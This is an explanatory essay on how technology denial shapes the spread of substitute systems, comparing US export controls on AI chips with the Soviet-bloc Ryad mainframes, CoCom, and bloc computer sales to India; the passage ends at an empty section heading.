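# How a country denied technology spreads its own systems to other countries: from Soviet Ryad computers to Chinese AI

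## What it means for a denied country's technology to spread abroad

Technology denial means withholding a technology from a rival state. Governments do this through sanctions, bans and export controls, which are laws that forbid firms to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without permission. During the Cold War, Western states coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc and China through a committee called CoCom. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China.

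Countries denied a technology often build substitutes and sometimes supply them to others. The Soviet bloc developed a joint family of mainframe computers, Ryad, and shared it across Comecon, the economic organisation of the socialist states. Chinese firms now offer chips and AI models to third countries, meaning states that neither impose the American controls nor are their main target. Some observers conclude that denial creates a parallel sphere, a group of states that depend on one supplier's technology, which is separate from the rival's and hard to abandon. Digital Watch's *Winning the AI race means winning developers in China* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the American chip designer Nvidia, has warned that shutting China out could split AI into incompatible systems. Huang's company loses sales to the controls, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. The warning also combines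 several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

### How an export control works

US export controls start with the Commerce Control List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, administers. A firm looks up the item it wants to ship, then checks whether the destination, buyer and intended use mean it needs a licence. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a firm that receives a licence commits to the stated use, must get fresh permission before passing the item to anyone else, and must submit to audits. Fines run up to $300,000 per violation, and a wilful breach can bring 20 years in prison. A separate Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei has been on it since 2019.

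American goods remain subject to American rules wherever they are, under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (April 2026 text), so a buyer in a third country cannot ignore the controls. If a dealer abroad sells an American server to a buyer in another country, the sale is a "re-export" and may need a licence from Washington. Giving the server to a new user in the same country is a "transfer" and may need one too.

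The rules also cover goods that other countries make. A foreign machine falls under them if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for the few destinations that the United States treats most strictly. So a $10,000 machine with $2,000 of such parts can go freely to most countries, but not to those few. For some sensitive items there is no minimum share.

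The foreign direct product rule can cover even an item that contains no American components, software or technology, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *US government clarifies, reorganizes and renames descriptions of how foreign produced items*. The item can fall under American law if specified American technology or software was used to make it, or to make essential equipment in the factory that produced it. BIS says essential equipment can include testing equipment. Each version of the rule applies only to particular products combined with particular destinations, uses or buyers. Within those limits, a factory in Asia can need the US government's permission to sell its own chips to a customer in Asia.

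Legal reach is one thing and obedience another. American officials may check a foreign customer before granting a licence and again after delivery, but they are supposed to respect the host country's laws as far as possible, and a firm that satisfies Washington must still satisfy its own government. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, give a simple account of why foreigners comply anyway. They model a dominant state that can cut others off from its goods or services. A firm or government abroad accepts that state's demands only as long as

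cost of complying ≤ value of doing business with access − value of doing business without it.

The dominant state's power shrinks whenever somebody else offers a decent alternative. A denied country's substitute therefore matters even to people who never buy it, because its availability makes it easier to refuse the dominant state.

The American controls also have a large gap. They generally don't cover software that its owner has published without restrictions on further sharing, with exceptions such as certain encryption code. That makes open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, much harder to control than chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares them with strong encryption, which the United States tried to keep from spreading in the 1990s. Knowledge of it spread through academic papers and open-source code, and the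 government had removed most of the restrictions by 2000.

### The layers of a stack

A technology stack is the layers of a computing system: chips, machines, networks, cloud services, software and, for AI, models. The tools and minerals used to make chips sit beneath them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how concentrated the supply of each layer is. The index is the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

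| Layer | Largest share, as of July 2026 | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, by use | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms together) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory to processor | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
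| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Denial is most effective in the middle of this table, where one firm can be the only source of something everyone needs. China has leverage too, because it refines nearly all the world's gallium and has already restricted its export. The figure for models comes from only one platform, through which developers reach many models, and it counts firms. When Akimitsu instead counted the countries that produce frontier models, the index for 2026, on data through July, was about 5,539, because nearly all frontier models come from the United States or China. World market shares are also a poor measure of what a denied country can make for itself at lower quality.

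Since each layer is a market of its own, a country can take one layer from one supplier and the next from its rival. Singapore has done this with its state-funded language model for Southeast Asia. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, the May 2026 version builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the developers measured its speed on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mixture at a university in the United Arab Emirates, where a Qwen model runs on processors from the American firm Cerebras. Singapore as a whole therefore can't usefully be placed in an American or a Chinese sphere, because the answer differs by layer.

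### From denial to a sphere, link by link

The argument that denial creates spheres has five steps, each of which can fail. A country denied technology builds a substitute. The substitute needs scale and allies, so the country exports it to partners. The partners come to depend on it, and separate rules take hold among them.

The threat of denial can be enough to make a country build a substitute. The United States long kept the ability to cut off its GPS satellite navigation in a crisis, and Woodward and Rogoyski attribute Europe's Galileo, China's BeiDou and Russia's revival of GLONASS to that possibility. Galileo is awkward for Washington because allies built it. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant state can keep others in its network by committing to limit its own coercion, but Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that such assurances are ever fully credible. A country that wants a substitute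 may still get stuck if it cannot buy or copy the only machine for a given step. It may also have less need to build one if smugglers or licensed sales still bring in enough of the original. Some firms can work on substitutes while others keep obtaining the original. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch that found Chinese firms designing American parts out of their products while others evaded the controls.

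Computing products need scale because designing a chip costs about as much for a thousand units as for a million, and a software platform improves as more programmers write for it. A new substitute starts out small, so it tends to start out worse. Foreign customers are one remedy. A big enough home market is another, so a country the size of China would not need foreign customers to reach scale. The basic model of Clayton and colleagues does not explain the spread abroad either, because it assumes that nobody can use another country's home-built alternative. When every government in the model protects itself, the result is many separate national systems. Two rival camps appear only if third countries prefer the denied country's product both to the leader's and to one of their own.

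If a denied country's factories cannot meet demand at home, foreign orders will probably wait. If its product is poor, a partner that can still buy the leading country's original needs another reason to switch, such as a lower price, cheap credit or distrust of the leading country. The easiest customer is probably another state that the leading country has cut off. The leading country can also attach conditions to its own offer. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

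How dependent a sale makes the buyer varies greatly between layers of technology. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reports that leaving a cloud provider can involve rewriting applications, moving large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, rebuilding customised models and retraining staff. Changing a model can be far easier. Singapore's national AI programme switched from a Meta model to Alibaba's Qwen in 2025, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists Google's Gemma among the other bases for the same family of models.

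Hedging means buying from both rivals to avoid depending on either, and it can work even when the purchases are uneven. Clayton and colleagues calculate that a supplier's power rises steeply as it approaches full control of an input. A state that holds 95 per cent of the supply has far more leverage than one with 85 per cent, because the extra tenth available elsewhere gives a medium-sized customer a workable alternative. A Chinese supplier with a tenth of some country's market may therefore weaken American leverage there without creating a Chinese sphere of influence, which may be what the customer wants. Hedging has limits, though, since Beijing could withhold the next generation of a model even if everyone already has the current version.

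The step from dependence to separate rules is perhaps the least automatic. A supplier can attach conditions to its sales, as Washington does, or sell without any, and the customer's own parliament may pass laws that cover both suppliers' products. A country that uses both suppliers' systems may have to meet two sets of foreign obligations.

### Three tests

Huang said in May 2025 that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a 'failure'* (2025). Even if he is right, his claim concerns development inside China. Showing that denial also caused the technology to spread abroad requires evidence about foreign sales, such as a customer that turned to the denied country after losing access to the original technology, or exports that began only after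 the home industry lost its foreign suppliers. Sales that were already growing before the denial are evidence against this explanation, as are buyers who chose on price.

A country that spreads its own stack abroad may still depend on its rival's parts, designs and software. Complete separation is too strict a test of independence. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) observes that no actor is fully autonomous, including the American firms, which rely on Asian factories and memory. It is more useful to ask, for each layer, what would stop working if the rival withdrew, and how soon. The dependence can be easy to miss. Under the American rules, a software key that renews an existing licence needs the same permission as the software itself, so a customer added to the Entity List may lose the use of equipment that has run for years. A country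 can also depend on its rival's designs. Comecon's factories built the Ryad machines, but largely to be compatible with IBM's.

A shared compliance regime is a set of rules that rival suppliers and their customers all accept, with some way to check compliance. CoCom was not such a regime, because the states it targeted had never agreed to it. An American licence does not qualify for the same reason, however strict its audits.

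Countries in parallel technology spheres can still share rules. Two suppliers could sell incompatible chips to two groups of countries and still admit the same inspectors to every data centre. Common technical standards, for which the American controls make some exemptions, would not replace those inspections, because they help equipment work together but provide no check on how people use it. A country can also mix suppliers and have no shared safety rules. Users of AI Singapore's Qwen-based model, for example, can run a Chinese model on American chips. AI Singapore released it under a permissive licence, with a notice that nobody had aligned it for safety and that users should do their own safety training.

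## The Ryad computers and how Comecon shared them, 1967 to 1991

In the mid-1960s, 26 Soviet institutes and bureaus were developing computers or their parts, and more than 30 plants were making them, according to the *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, by V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, who later became chief designer of the Ryad family. Machines from different plants generally could not share programs, storage devices or printers. One plant made a range of compatible machines, the Ural, but Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, doubts that it built more than 1,000 of them. They were also poor at data processing, the record-keeping work that offices and ministries needed.

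IBM, the American company that dominated the world computer market, had announced the System/360 family of computers in 1964. Large and small models ran the same programs, so a railway yard that outgrew its computer could move to a bigger one without rewriting its software. IBM had built more than 35,000 of these machines by 1970. Soviet planners wanted a similar family of computers.

### Choosing IBM's design

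The state plan for 1966 ordered a preliminary design under the name Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series". According to Przhijalkovskiy, the engineers mostly argued about the embargo. Some doubted the sense of reproducing an American design without steady access to its documentation, and thought it might be better to improve on it. In January 1967 a commission under the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn favoured IBM's design, because much software already existed for it and the commission presumed that the Soviet Union could obtain it. Tests at the Institute of Applied Mathematics had also shown that System/360 programs needed only a third to two-thirds as much memory as programs for the leading Soviet machines.

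The first official announcement, in December 1967, implied that the Ryad project was purely Soviet. By 1968 the Soviet Union was trying to bring in its allies, and in December 1969 it signed a cooperation agreement with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. The official history dated the decision to that signing, but Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, says a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the plan to copy the System/360 about five years before. Romania and Cuba joined in 1973 and contributed little.

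Accounts differ on how willing the allies were. Przhijalkovskiy remembers steadily growing interest, above all from Ivan Popov, a deputy head of the Bulgarian government. Goodman describes a campaign of persuasion that went well in Bulgaria, Hungary and East Germany and badly elsewhere. Poland wanted to keep building its ODRA computers, which followed designs from the British firm ICL. Czechoslovakia had its own programme, and Romania preferred French help. The accounts are compatible if each government was looking after its own industry. Bulgaria had almost no computer industry and stood to gain one, while Poland already had a working product.

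East Germany argued for IBM's design because its engineers were already copying it. In 1969 B. I. Rameev, a deputy chief designer on the Soviet team, suggested switching to a design that ICL and the German firm Siemens built under licence from the American company RCA. Those machines were easier to obtain, and Przhijalkovskiy says the Europeans were ready to help develop them in the Soviet Union. Rameev's opponents answered that the project had gone too far to change course, and that IBM had better software, which they could obtain even under the embargo. The leadership sided with them in December, and Rameev left the project.

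The CIA's declassified study *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) gives two motives for making Ryad a joint project. Soviet planners hoped to save time and resources by using East European engineers and factories, and they wanted Eastern Europe to rely less on the West for computing equipment. The CIA offers no evidence for the second motive, but Goodman also describes a Soviet wish to bind the allies closer through technical interdependence. He adds a military reason, since armies with compatible computers could more easily share command and communications systems.

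### What CoCom stopped and what it let through

CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish a member. Its governments kept a common list of embargoed goods and met weekly in Paris to consider exceptions, which required unanimous consent. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter from the US Office of Technology Assessment, reports that CoCom refused 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States had objected to 30 of those 31. Computers were the largest item, and the value of approved computer sales rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977. The controls were probably stricter than the approval rate suggests, because firms had little reason to request what they expected CoCom to refuse.

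Western governments decided which computers could be sold to the East mainly by speed. A US presidential decision from before CoCom's 1974 review, preserved in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), raised the speed limit for simplified approval from 8 million to 32 million bits per second (the "processing data rate"). The buyer had to promise peaceful use and give the seller access to the computer room. The seller had to visit every month, or every quarter for a slower machine, and report back. Officials decided case by case on computers above the limit. According to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, Washington kept Britain engaged in CoCom by letting it sell its slower computers to the East while strictly controlling faster ones. By January 1985 the practical limit was 48 million bits per second. Defense Department officials called it a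 "red line", but Commerce officials said in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* that it only led to closer scrutiny.

The same presidential decision still restricted the means to design and manufacture computers, memories and electronic components. So a Soviet ministry could buy a mid-sized Western computer much more easily than it could learn to make one.

These controls did not always work. The Soviet Union secretly acquired System/360 machines in the mid-to-late 1960s and began copying them then. American investigators found illegal activity in Western Europe in nearly 80 per cent of the cases they reviewed. Companies in allied countries also won sales that the US government had blocked. In 1978 President Carter refused the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision nine months later, but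 the contract eventually went to a French company.

The record is mixed on the first test set out earlier, whether denial caused the spread. The embargo helps to explain why the bloc manufactured its own mainframes, the large central computers of the period, but not the timing. CoCom had been operating since 1950, and there is no evidence in the record that the Soviet Union lost access to Western computers shortly before 1967. The recent changes were that Soviet leaders, worried about slowing growth, had come to want computers for running the economy, and that IBM had shown how to build a family of them. Goodman thinks the Soviet armed forces could have had better machines years earlier if they had pressed for them. He also thinks the country denied itself much of the benefit of computing by keeping its distance from the international industry, including by restricting its specialists' travel.

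RCA and several Japanese manufacturers also used IBM's architecture, hoping to win over its customers, so copying IBM does not prove that a country was under embargo.

The link between Western denial and Ryad's spread to Eastern Europe is weaker still. If Moscow wanted its allies to rely less on Western suppliers, those suppliers must still have been selling to them. Poland was building computers under a British licence when it came under pressure to switch to Ryad. For such a country, joining meant giving up some available Western technology.

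### What compatibility meant

A computer's architecture is the set of features that programs depend on, as distinct from the circuits that carry them out. Amdahl (1964), one of the System/360's designers, describes the aim of making its large and small models compatible "at the program bit level", meaning that the same string of ones and zeros had to have the same effect on every model. For Ryad computers to run IBM's programs in the same way, their engineers had to match several layers of the system.

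At the most basic level, Ryad adopted IBM's instruction set, the list of operations such as "add" or "compare" and the numerical code for each. It also adopted IBM's data formats, including the eight-bit byte. The BESM-6, a powerful Soviet scientific computer, grouped its bits in sixes, and the widely used Minsk-32 grouped them in sevens, so exchanging data with IBM machines would have been very awkward without the switch to eight.

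Most of the machines carried out each instruction with a microprogram, a stored sequence of smaller steps. To add two numbers, for example, a computer has to fetch them, pass them through its adding circuits and store the result. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) found that IBM's microprograms were practically useless to the Soviet engineers, because Ryad's circuits ran at different speeds. The designers of the ES-1020 seem to have tried them anyway, which may be why its first units failed. ("ES", from the Russian for Unified System, was the family's official name.) The engineers then wrote microprograms that produced the same results as IBM's by different steps.

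Input-output channels are controllers that move data between the memory and devices such as disks and printers, so that the central processor can do other work. Goodman reports that Ryad's channel connections were the same as IBM's and that users could exchange major units with relatively little difficulty. The CIA was less sure in 1980, noting that many of the bloc's peripherals (the attached devices) had their own designs, which made it hard to connect Western ones. Punched cards, magnetic tapes and removable disk packs could be moved between Ryad and IBM machines to some extent.

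Finally, the bloc needed an operating system, the software that shares out a computer's memory and devices among jobs. It adapted IBM's two main ones as DOS ES and OS ES. Western experts judged that the adaptation took about as long as IBM had taken to write the originals. The commands and system messages stayed in English, and operators at some sites kept a dictionary beside them.

Compatibility with IBM's machines gave the Ryad countries access to software on which, by Goodman's estimate, IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of years of labour. He saw no effective way to withhold it, because thousands of IBM customers around the world had copies and the Soviet Union, which legally owned some IBM systems, could take part in SHARE, the users' group that exchanged programs. According to the CIA's 1980 study, technical information, both open and proprietary,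 helped the Ryad designers more than dismantling IBM's machines did.

The Comecon countries reused less IBM software than they had hoped. Many IBM programs needed more memory or disk space than a Ryad installation had, and others were written for Western business practices. Soviet users mostly ran rewritten Minsk-32 programs. Hungarian users failed to get a System/360 program to run on an ES-1020, but the East German ES-1040 ran an IBM operating system without modification.

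Goodman calls the Ryad computers a "functional duplication". The bloc reproduced what IBM's computers did but not their parts, and no Ryad model exactly matched any IBM model in its arithmetic and storage. For the circuits, Soviet engineers tried to copy the 7400 series of chips from Texas Instruments, but their manufacturing methods lagged, so they had to add a transistor to the design to reach comparable speeds.

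The programme began with seven models. The speeds below for the ES-1010, ES-1020, ES-1030 and ES-1040 are CIA figures from 1977. Przhijalkovskiy lists three of these four machines, and his figures are close to the CIA's.

| Model | Designed in | Actual speed, thousand operations per second | Planned speed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 | Hungary | 5–7 | 10 | In production by May 1973 |
| ES-1020 | Soviet Union (Minsk) | 15–17 | 20 | In production from late 1972 |
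| ES-1021 | Czechoslovakia | – | – | In production by early 1974 |
| ES-1030 | Soviet Union (Yerevan) | 60–70 | 100 | In production from late 1972 |
| ES-1040 | East Germany | 250–300 | 380 | In production by early 1974 |
| ES-1050 | Soviet Union (Moscow) | 450–500 | 500 | Designed by 1973, few delivered by 1977 |
| ES-1060 | Soviet Union (Moscow) | – | 2,000 | In production from 1977 |

Two of the seven were hardly IBM-compatible. Hungary's ES-1010 was a small French computer, built under licence and modified to work with Ryad peripherals. Czechoslovakia's ES-1021 lacked part of the IBM instruction set, and Goodman says that the partners accepted it for political reasons, to secure Czechoslovakia's participation. The ES-1050 had the right architecture, but its circuits were a poor choice. Its designers used a fast type of chip that ran extremely hot, and mounted it on boards with 12 layers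 of wiring, where American engineers typically used no more than four. Some units barely worked for long periods after installation.

### Who made what

An intergovernmental commission ran the programme, always under a deputy chairman of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. A council of chief designers, also under a Soviet head, set the common standards for documents, connections and parts. By the commission's own count, the project involved 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 other workers at 70 factories.

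The system's rules included Soviet military inspection. In January 1969 the council gave inspectors from the Soviet Defence Ministry final control over the development of each product, despite sharp criticism from the Hungarians, the Czechoslovaks and some Soviet producers. Przhijalkovskiy thinks this did more harm than good. He says the ministry bought no more than a fifth of the output, so most of the machines went to civilian customers, who paid extra for them, and the paperwork hampered routine exchanges with foreign partners. His colleague Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, defends military standards as a guarantee of quality but admits that the machines were not reliable enough.

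Countries specialised more in peripherals than in processors. Poland concentrated on line printers, Hungary on graphics devices and Bulgaria on disk drives. According to Kandilarov's *The Electronic Issue in the Bulgarian Economic Policy*, Bulgaria began building 14 plants because it expected large orders from the Soviet Union, and electronics became a crucial branch of its economy in the 1970s and early 1980s. Nearly every installation that outsiders could examine contained equipment from several countries.

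That made the members depend on each other, though unevenly. Hungary sent about 80 per cent of its Ryads to the Soviet Union in the early 1970s, and East Germany sent about a third. The Soviet Union exported more than 200 between 1972 and 1977, mostly to Eastern Europe, with a few to India and other non-members. Goodman reports that Soviet organisations could get whatever they wanted from most of their partners' industries, while much of the Soviet computer industry, including some work on Ryad, remained closed to those partners.

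Moscow had launched the programme partly to reduce its allies' reliance on Western suppliers, but the programme gave them new reasons to buy from the West. The Soviet Union could not, or would not, supply its partners with enough chips, so Hungary relied heavily on Western components for the ES-1010, and East Germany mixed American, West German and Japanese parts with its own and Soviet ones. Bulgaria could machine disk drives but apparently could not make the magnetic heads that read and write the data, and between 1972 and 1974 it bought large numbers of them in the West, legally and illegally.

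Some Comecon members held back from the Ryad program. According to Holland, repeated announcements in 1971 and 1972 that the machines were about to arrive disappointed the East European partners and caused dissension among them. Planners had counted on Poland as a major producer of the ES-1030, but by the end of 1975 it had built only one prototype. Poland kept promoting its own ODRA computers, then brought out the ES-1032, which the CIA believed in 1977 to be an independent Polish design. As far as Goodman knew, no Ryad processor made in Czechoslovakia had left the country.

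Romania seems to have hedged the most between the Soviet bloc and the West. It sat on the Ryad commission from 1973, but Goodman describes its computing as separate from the Soviet Union's. By 1976 the American manufacturer Control Data had opened a subsidiary there to make computer peripherals, Phenomenal World (2021) reports. Neither Romania's Comecon membership nor CoCom's controls prevented this.

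The second test is what would have stopped working if Western suppliers had withdrawn. Most installed Ryads would probably have kept running because the bloc owned and serviced them, though high-quality magnetic tape would have run short. The factories were more vulnerable because they used Western machinery to make chips, circuit boards and memories. Future models depended on the West most of all. The partners based their next generation, Ryad-2, on IBM's System/370, and Czechoslovak engineers used an IBM 370 to test the operating system for their new model. The CIA expected copying to become harder as IBM moved more of its operating software into proprietary microprograms.

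The third test concerns rules. Under the presidential decision described above, a Communist-built computer that contained Western equipment or was made with Western production technology was supposed to come with an assurance of peaceful use and a right of access to the plant. The United States alone set these conditions, and they applied to individual sales. Soviet military inspectors enforced different rules on the same family of machines, and no common body checked compliance with both.

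### Output, breakdowns and the lag

The CIA estimated that Comecon's factories built about 1,700 Ryads from 1971 to 1975, roughly 80 per cent of them in the Soviet Union. A Soviet official had hinted at a target of 12,000 to 15,000, which would mean the factories built 10 to 15 per cent of the target. Goodman guesses that they built perhaps a third of the plan. Both comparisons are uncertain because the planners never published a figure. Annual output rose quickly, from 10 machines in 1971 to almost 900 in 1975. Even then, Ryad made up only 17 per cent of the value of Soviet computer production, since most of the industry was making military, scientific and industrial computers outside the shared family.

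A shortage of good chips limited Ryad production, and the armed forces had first choice of those available. Workers inserted components by hand, while Western factories used machines. Every model for which the CIA had figures shipped with about a quarter of the memory its designers had planned, which helps explain why so much IBM software would not fit.

Users of the ES-1020 and ES-1030 complained of overheating and of disk drives that failed when dust got in. The CIA also had reports of fires at ES-1020 sites, possibly caused by the materials in the circuit boards. Replacing a faulty part could take a year, compared with hours or days in the United States. Goodman quotes a Soviet account of an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan that had run an ES-1020 for three years without air conditioning and got three hours of work a day out of it, when the norm was fifteen. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified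 System of Computers* (Davis and Goodman, 1978) cites a 1977 *Pravda* article in which the commission's own chairman, M. E. Rakovskiy, criticised how inefficiently the country was using its computers.

Central planning made this hard to fix. A factory met its targets by shipping processors, and planners assigned its customers, so it lost nothing by neglecting them. Goodman thought that by 1979 this was a bigger obstacle than any shortage of hardware. He argued that an American computer maker that gave such poor service would have lost its customers, whereas ordinary Soviet users could only wait.

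Estimates of how far Soviet computing lagged behind the West depend on what is measured. In 1977 the CIA estimated the overall lag at roughly ten years. In 1980 it estimated that the gap in general-purpose computers had been about seven years in the mid-1970s, which matches the interval between the first System/360 machines in 1965 and serial production of the ES-1020 in late 1972. It expected the gap to grow, with the bloc in the late 1980s using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. Copying contributed to the gap because the bloc could not begin work on a model until IBM had shown what to build.

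Despite the lag, several thousand Ryads were in operation by 1979, and Goodman thought one could reasonably call Comecon's combined industry the second-largest computer company in the world. For the first time, ordinary Soviet users had disk storage and printers that could handle Cyrillic. Petrov's *A Cyber-Socialism at Home and Abroad* uses the history of the Bulgarian computer to question the conventional view that the bloc fell irreversibly behind. Bulgaria is probably the best case for his argument, because it had the weakest technology of the original partners but ended up supplying the others with disk drives.

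### How the family lost its customers

Levin dates the end of the Ryad era to the arrival of the personal computer. The Ryad family did not offer equipment that let a substantial number of people work interactively at screens until between 1985 and 1987. By then, a single user could have a personal computer with ready-made programs. The Ryad organisations had tried many times to mass-produce standard software packages, with limited results.

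Western governments then relaxed the controls, and the countries that had shared Ryad could seek Western computers far more advanced than any Ryad model. Around the time of German unification in 1990, CoCom began to let companies request licences for computers with data rates of up to 1,000 million bits per second, which included IBM's large 3090 mainframes, the trade paper Tech Monitor reported. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed not to re-export computers, so they could expect favourable treatment for systems twice as fast. CoCom also lifted most controls on exports to East Germany.

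Ryad's compatibility with IBM mainframes made it easier for users to switch to IBM. Western firms that copied IBM's architecture had hoped to attract its customers, who could keep running the same programs. In Eastern Europe, compatibility helped IBM attract users of the copies. An office that had spent fifteen years on DOS ES had programs, data formats and staff better suited to IBM's mainframes than to those of a manufacturer with an unrelated design. Little in the Ryad design itself kept users from switching, though they would still have had some work to do because of local changes to the operating systems.

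Central planning, which assigned suppliers, and CoCom's limits on the alternatives had together kept customers with Ryad. In that sense, denial probably did more to preserve Ryad's market than to create it. The evidence is not enough to determine how much each mattered, because the controls, the planning system and Soviet authority over Eastern Europe all gave way within a few years of each other, while cheap personal computers were spreading.

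Bulgaria's disk-drive industry, which had a mandate to supply all of Comecon, was the clearest example of the bloc's division of labour, and it sought American partners. Before the bloc broke up, Bulgaria's disk-drive organisation signed a letter of intent to distribute products from Western Digital, a Californian firm, and to supply parts to its Singapore plant, Tech Monitor reported. After the Soviet collapse, according to a later Tech Monitor report, the drive maker DZU won a contract to build disk assemblies at its Stara Zagora plant for another Californian company, Aura Associates. Bulgaria could still sell the skills it had acquired for Ryad, although the computers themselves no longer had a protected market.

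## Soviet-bloc technology outside Comecon and the rules attached to it, 1960s to 1991

Inside Comecon, planners decided who received a Ryad computer. Buyers elsewhere could usually also get an offer from IBM or a European firm, so their choices are a better guide to what the bloc's technology was worth. India, which belonged to neither alliance, bought computers from both sides for much of the Cold War.

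### India buys from both sides

India's first digital computers went to the Indian Statistical Institute in Calcutta, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis ran. Between 1950 and 1954 he had several informal conversations in Washington about aid towards buying a computer. According to The Caravan's *Chasing the Machine*, his reputation was the obstacle, though he did not know it. In 1953 the American embassy in Delhi had described him to the State Department as a notorious Soviet sympathiser.

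The institute acquired a British computer, the HEC-2M, and a Soviet Ural. The Caravan describes the Ural as a Soviet gift, while Rajaraman (2014), in *History of Computing in India, 1955-2010*, says the institute ordered it with United Nations assistance. American suspicion probably helped the Soviet machine reach Calcutta, but the West as a whole had not shut India out, since the institute also obtained the British one. It used both until 1964, when IBM installed a 1401 there, according to Dataquest's *1956 1965 the beginning*.

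India also spread its new engineering schools among foreign patrons. The Soviet Union supported the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Bombay, the United States the one in Kanpur, West Germany the one in Madras and Britain the one in Delhi. The schools tended to get computers from their patrons' countries. *Aligning India in the Cold War Era* (Bassett, 2009) describes Kanpur students using an IBM 1620 in about 1964, while Bombay had a Soviet Minsk-2. The pattern was not strict, even in Bombay. itihaasa's *Computer Culture in IIT Bombay in the Early 1970s*, an oral-history entry, lists an American Control Data computer there alongside the Minsk.

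Money influenced India's choices at least as much as politics did. The Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Bombay had built its own computer, the TIFRAC, around 1960. By then India was short of foreign currency, and a US-led group of creditors had made rescue loans conditional on opening Indian markets to Western capital. MIT's *The tech revolution that wasn’t* reports that India could no longer afford to import larger memories for the TIFRAC, which became obsolete almost as soon as the engineers had finished it. Soviet-bloc suppliers had an advantage over American ones, which required dollars, because India could pay them in rupees that they then spent on Indian goods.

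IBM left India in 1978, after the government told foreign companies to reduce their stakes in their Indian subsidiaries. Rajaraman treats that year as one of four turning points in Indian computing. Indian manufacturers and other Western firms took much of the business, and a state-owned Indian company looked after the IBM computers that remained. This suggests that Soviet-bloc machines were not nearly as good as Western ones, since IBM's departure should otherwise have been a great opportunity for them.

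### Bulgaria's foreign customers

Bulgaria, which supplied Comecon with disk drives, also sold electronics to 54 countries, and India was its largest market in Asia. The historian Victor Petrov, whose book *Balkan Cyberia* (2023) covers the Bulgarian industry, gave these figures in a lecture summarised in the Computer History Museum's *Cold War Computing* (2025). Logic magazine mentions Bulgarian machines in Indian nuclear research and at Mozambique's statistical authority. According to The Caravan's *Culture Vulture*, India's trade with Bulgaria was minor compared with its Soviet trade, but India was crucial for Bulgaria.

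Bulgarian specialists who sold technology in India seem to have picked up new ways of doing business there rather than spreading their own. At home they had sold to ministries that had little choice. In India they had to compete with international firms and protected local ones. Petrov found that they learned to advertise, negotiate and look after customers, and then used those skills in their dealings with other socialist countries.

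The number of countries is a poor guide to the size of the sales. In *Socialist Silicon Valley*, a review of Petrov's book, Duančić (2025) stresses that Bulgaria's fortunes depended on the captive Comecon market. He puts Bulgaria's share of the bloc's electronics trade at 45 per cent, while the lecture summary puts its share of the bloc's electronics exports at 47 per cent. Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, supposedly joked that his country had colonies and that the Soviet Union was the biggest. By the 1980s, the investment Bulgaria needed to keep up on world markets was becoming prohibitively expensive.

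Bulgaria also drew on the West to develop its technology. In the 1960s it bought a licence from Fujitsu to produce a version of the Japanese firm's FACOM computer, and Bulgarian engineers trained in Japan, which was a member of CoCom. The citation for the *Barbara Jelavich Book Prize*, awarded by ASEEES, an American association of specialists on the region, praises Petrov for rejecting the idea that the Cold War split computing into two separate camps. His view fits Bulgaria's suppliers and Indian customers well, but it fits Comecon less well because the protected market there paid for most of the industry.

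China received Soviet computer technology earlier, in the late 1950s, when Soviet specialists gave it the designs of two computers, the M-3 and the BESM. Chinese engineers built their first machines from these designs. The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960 as the two governments fell out, but China kept designing computers with what it had learned.

### What limited sales

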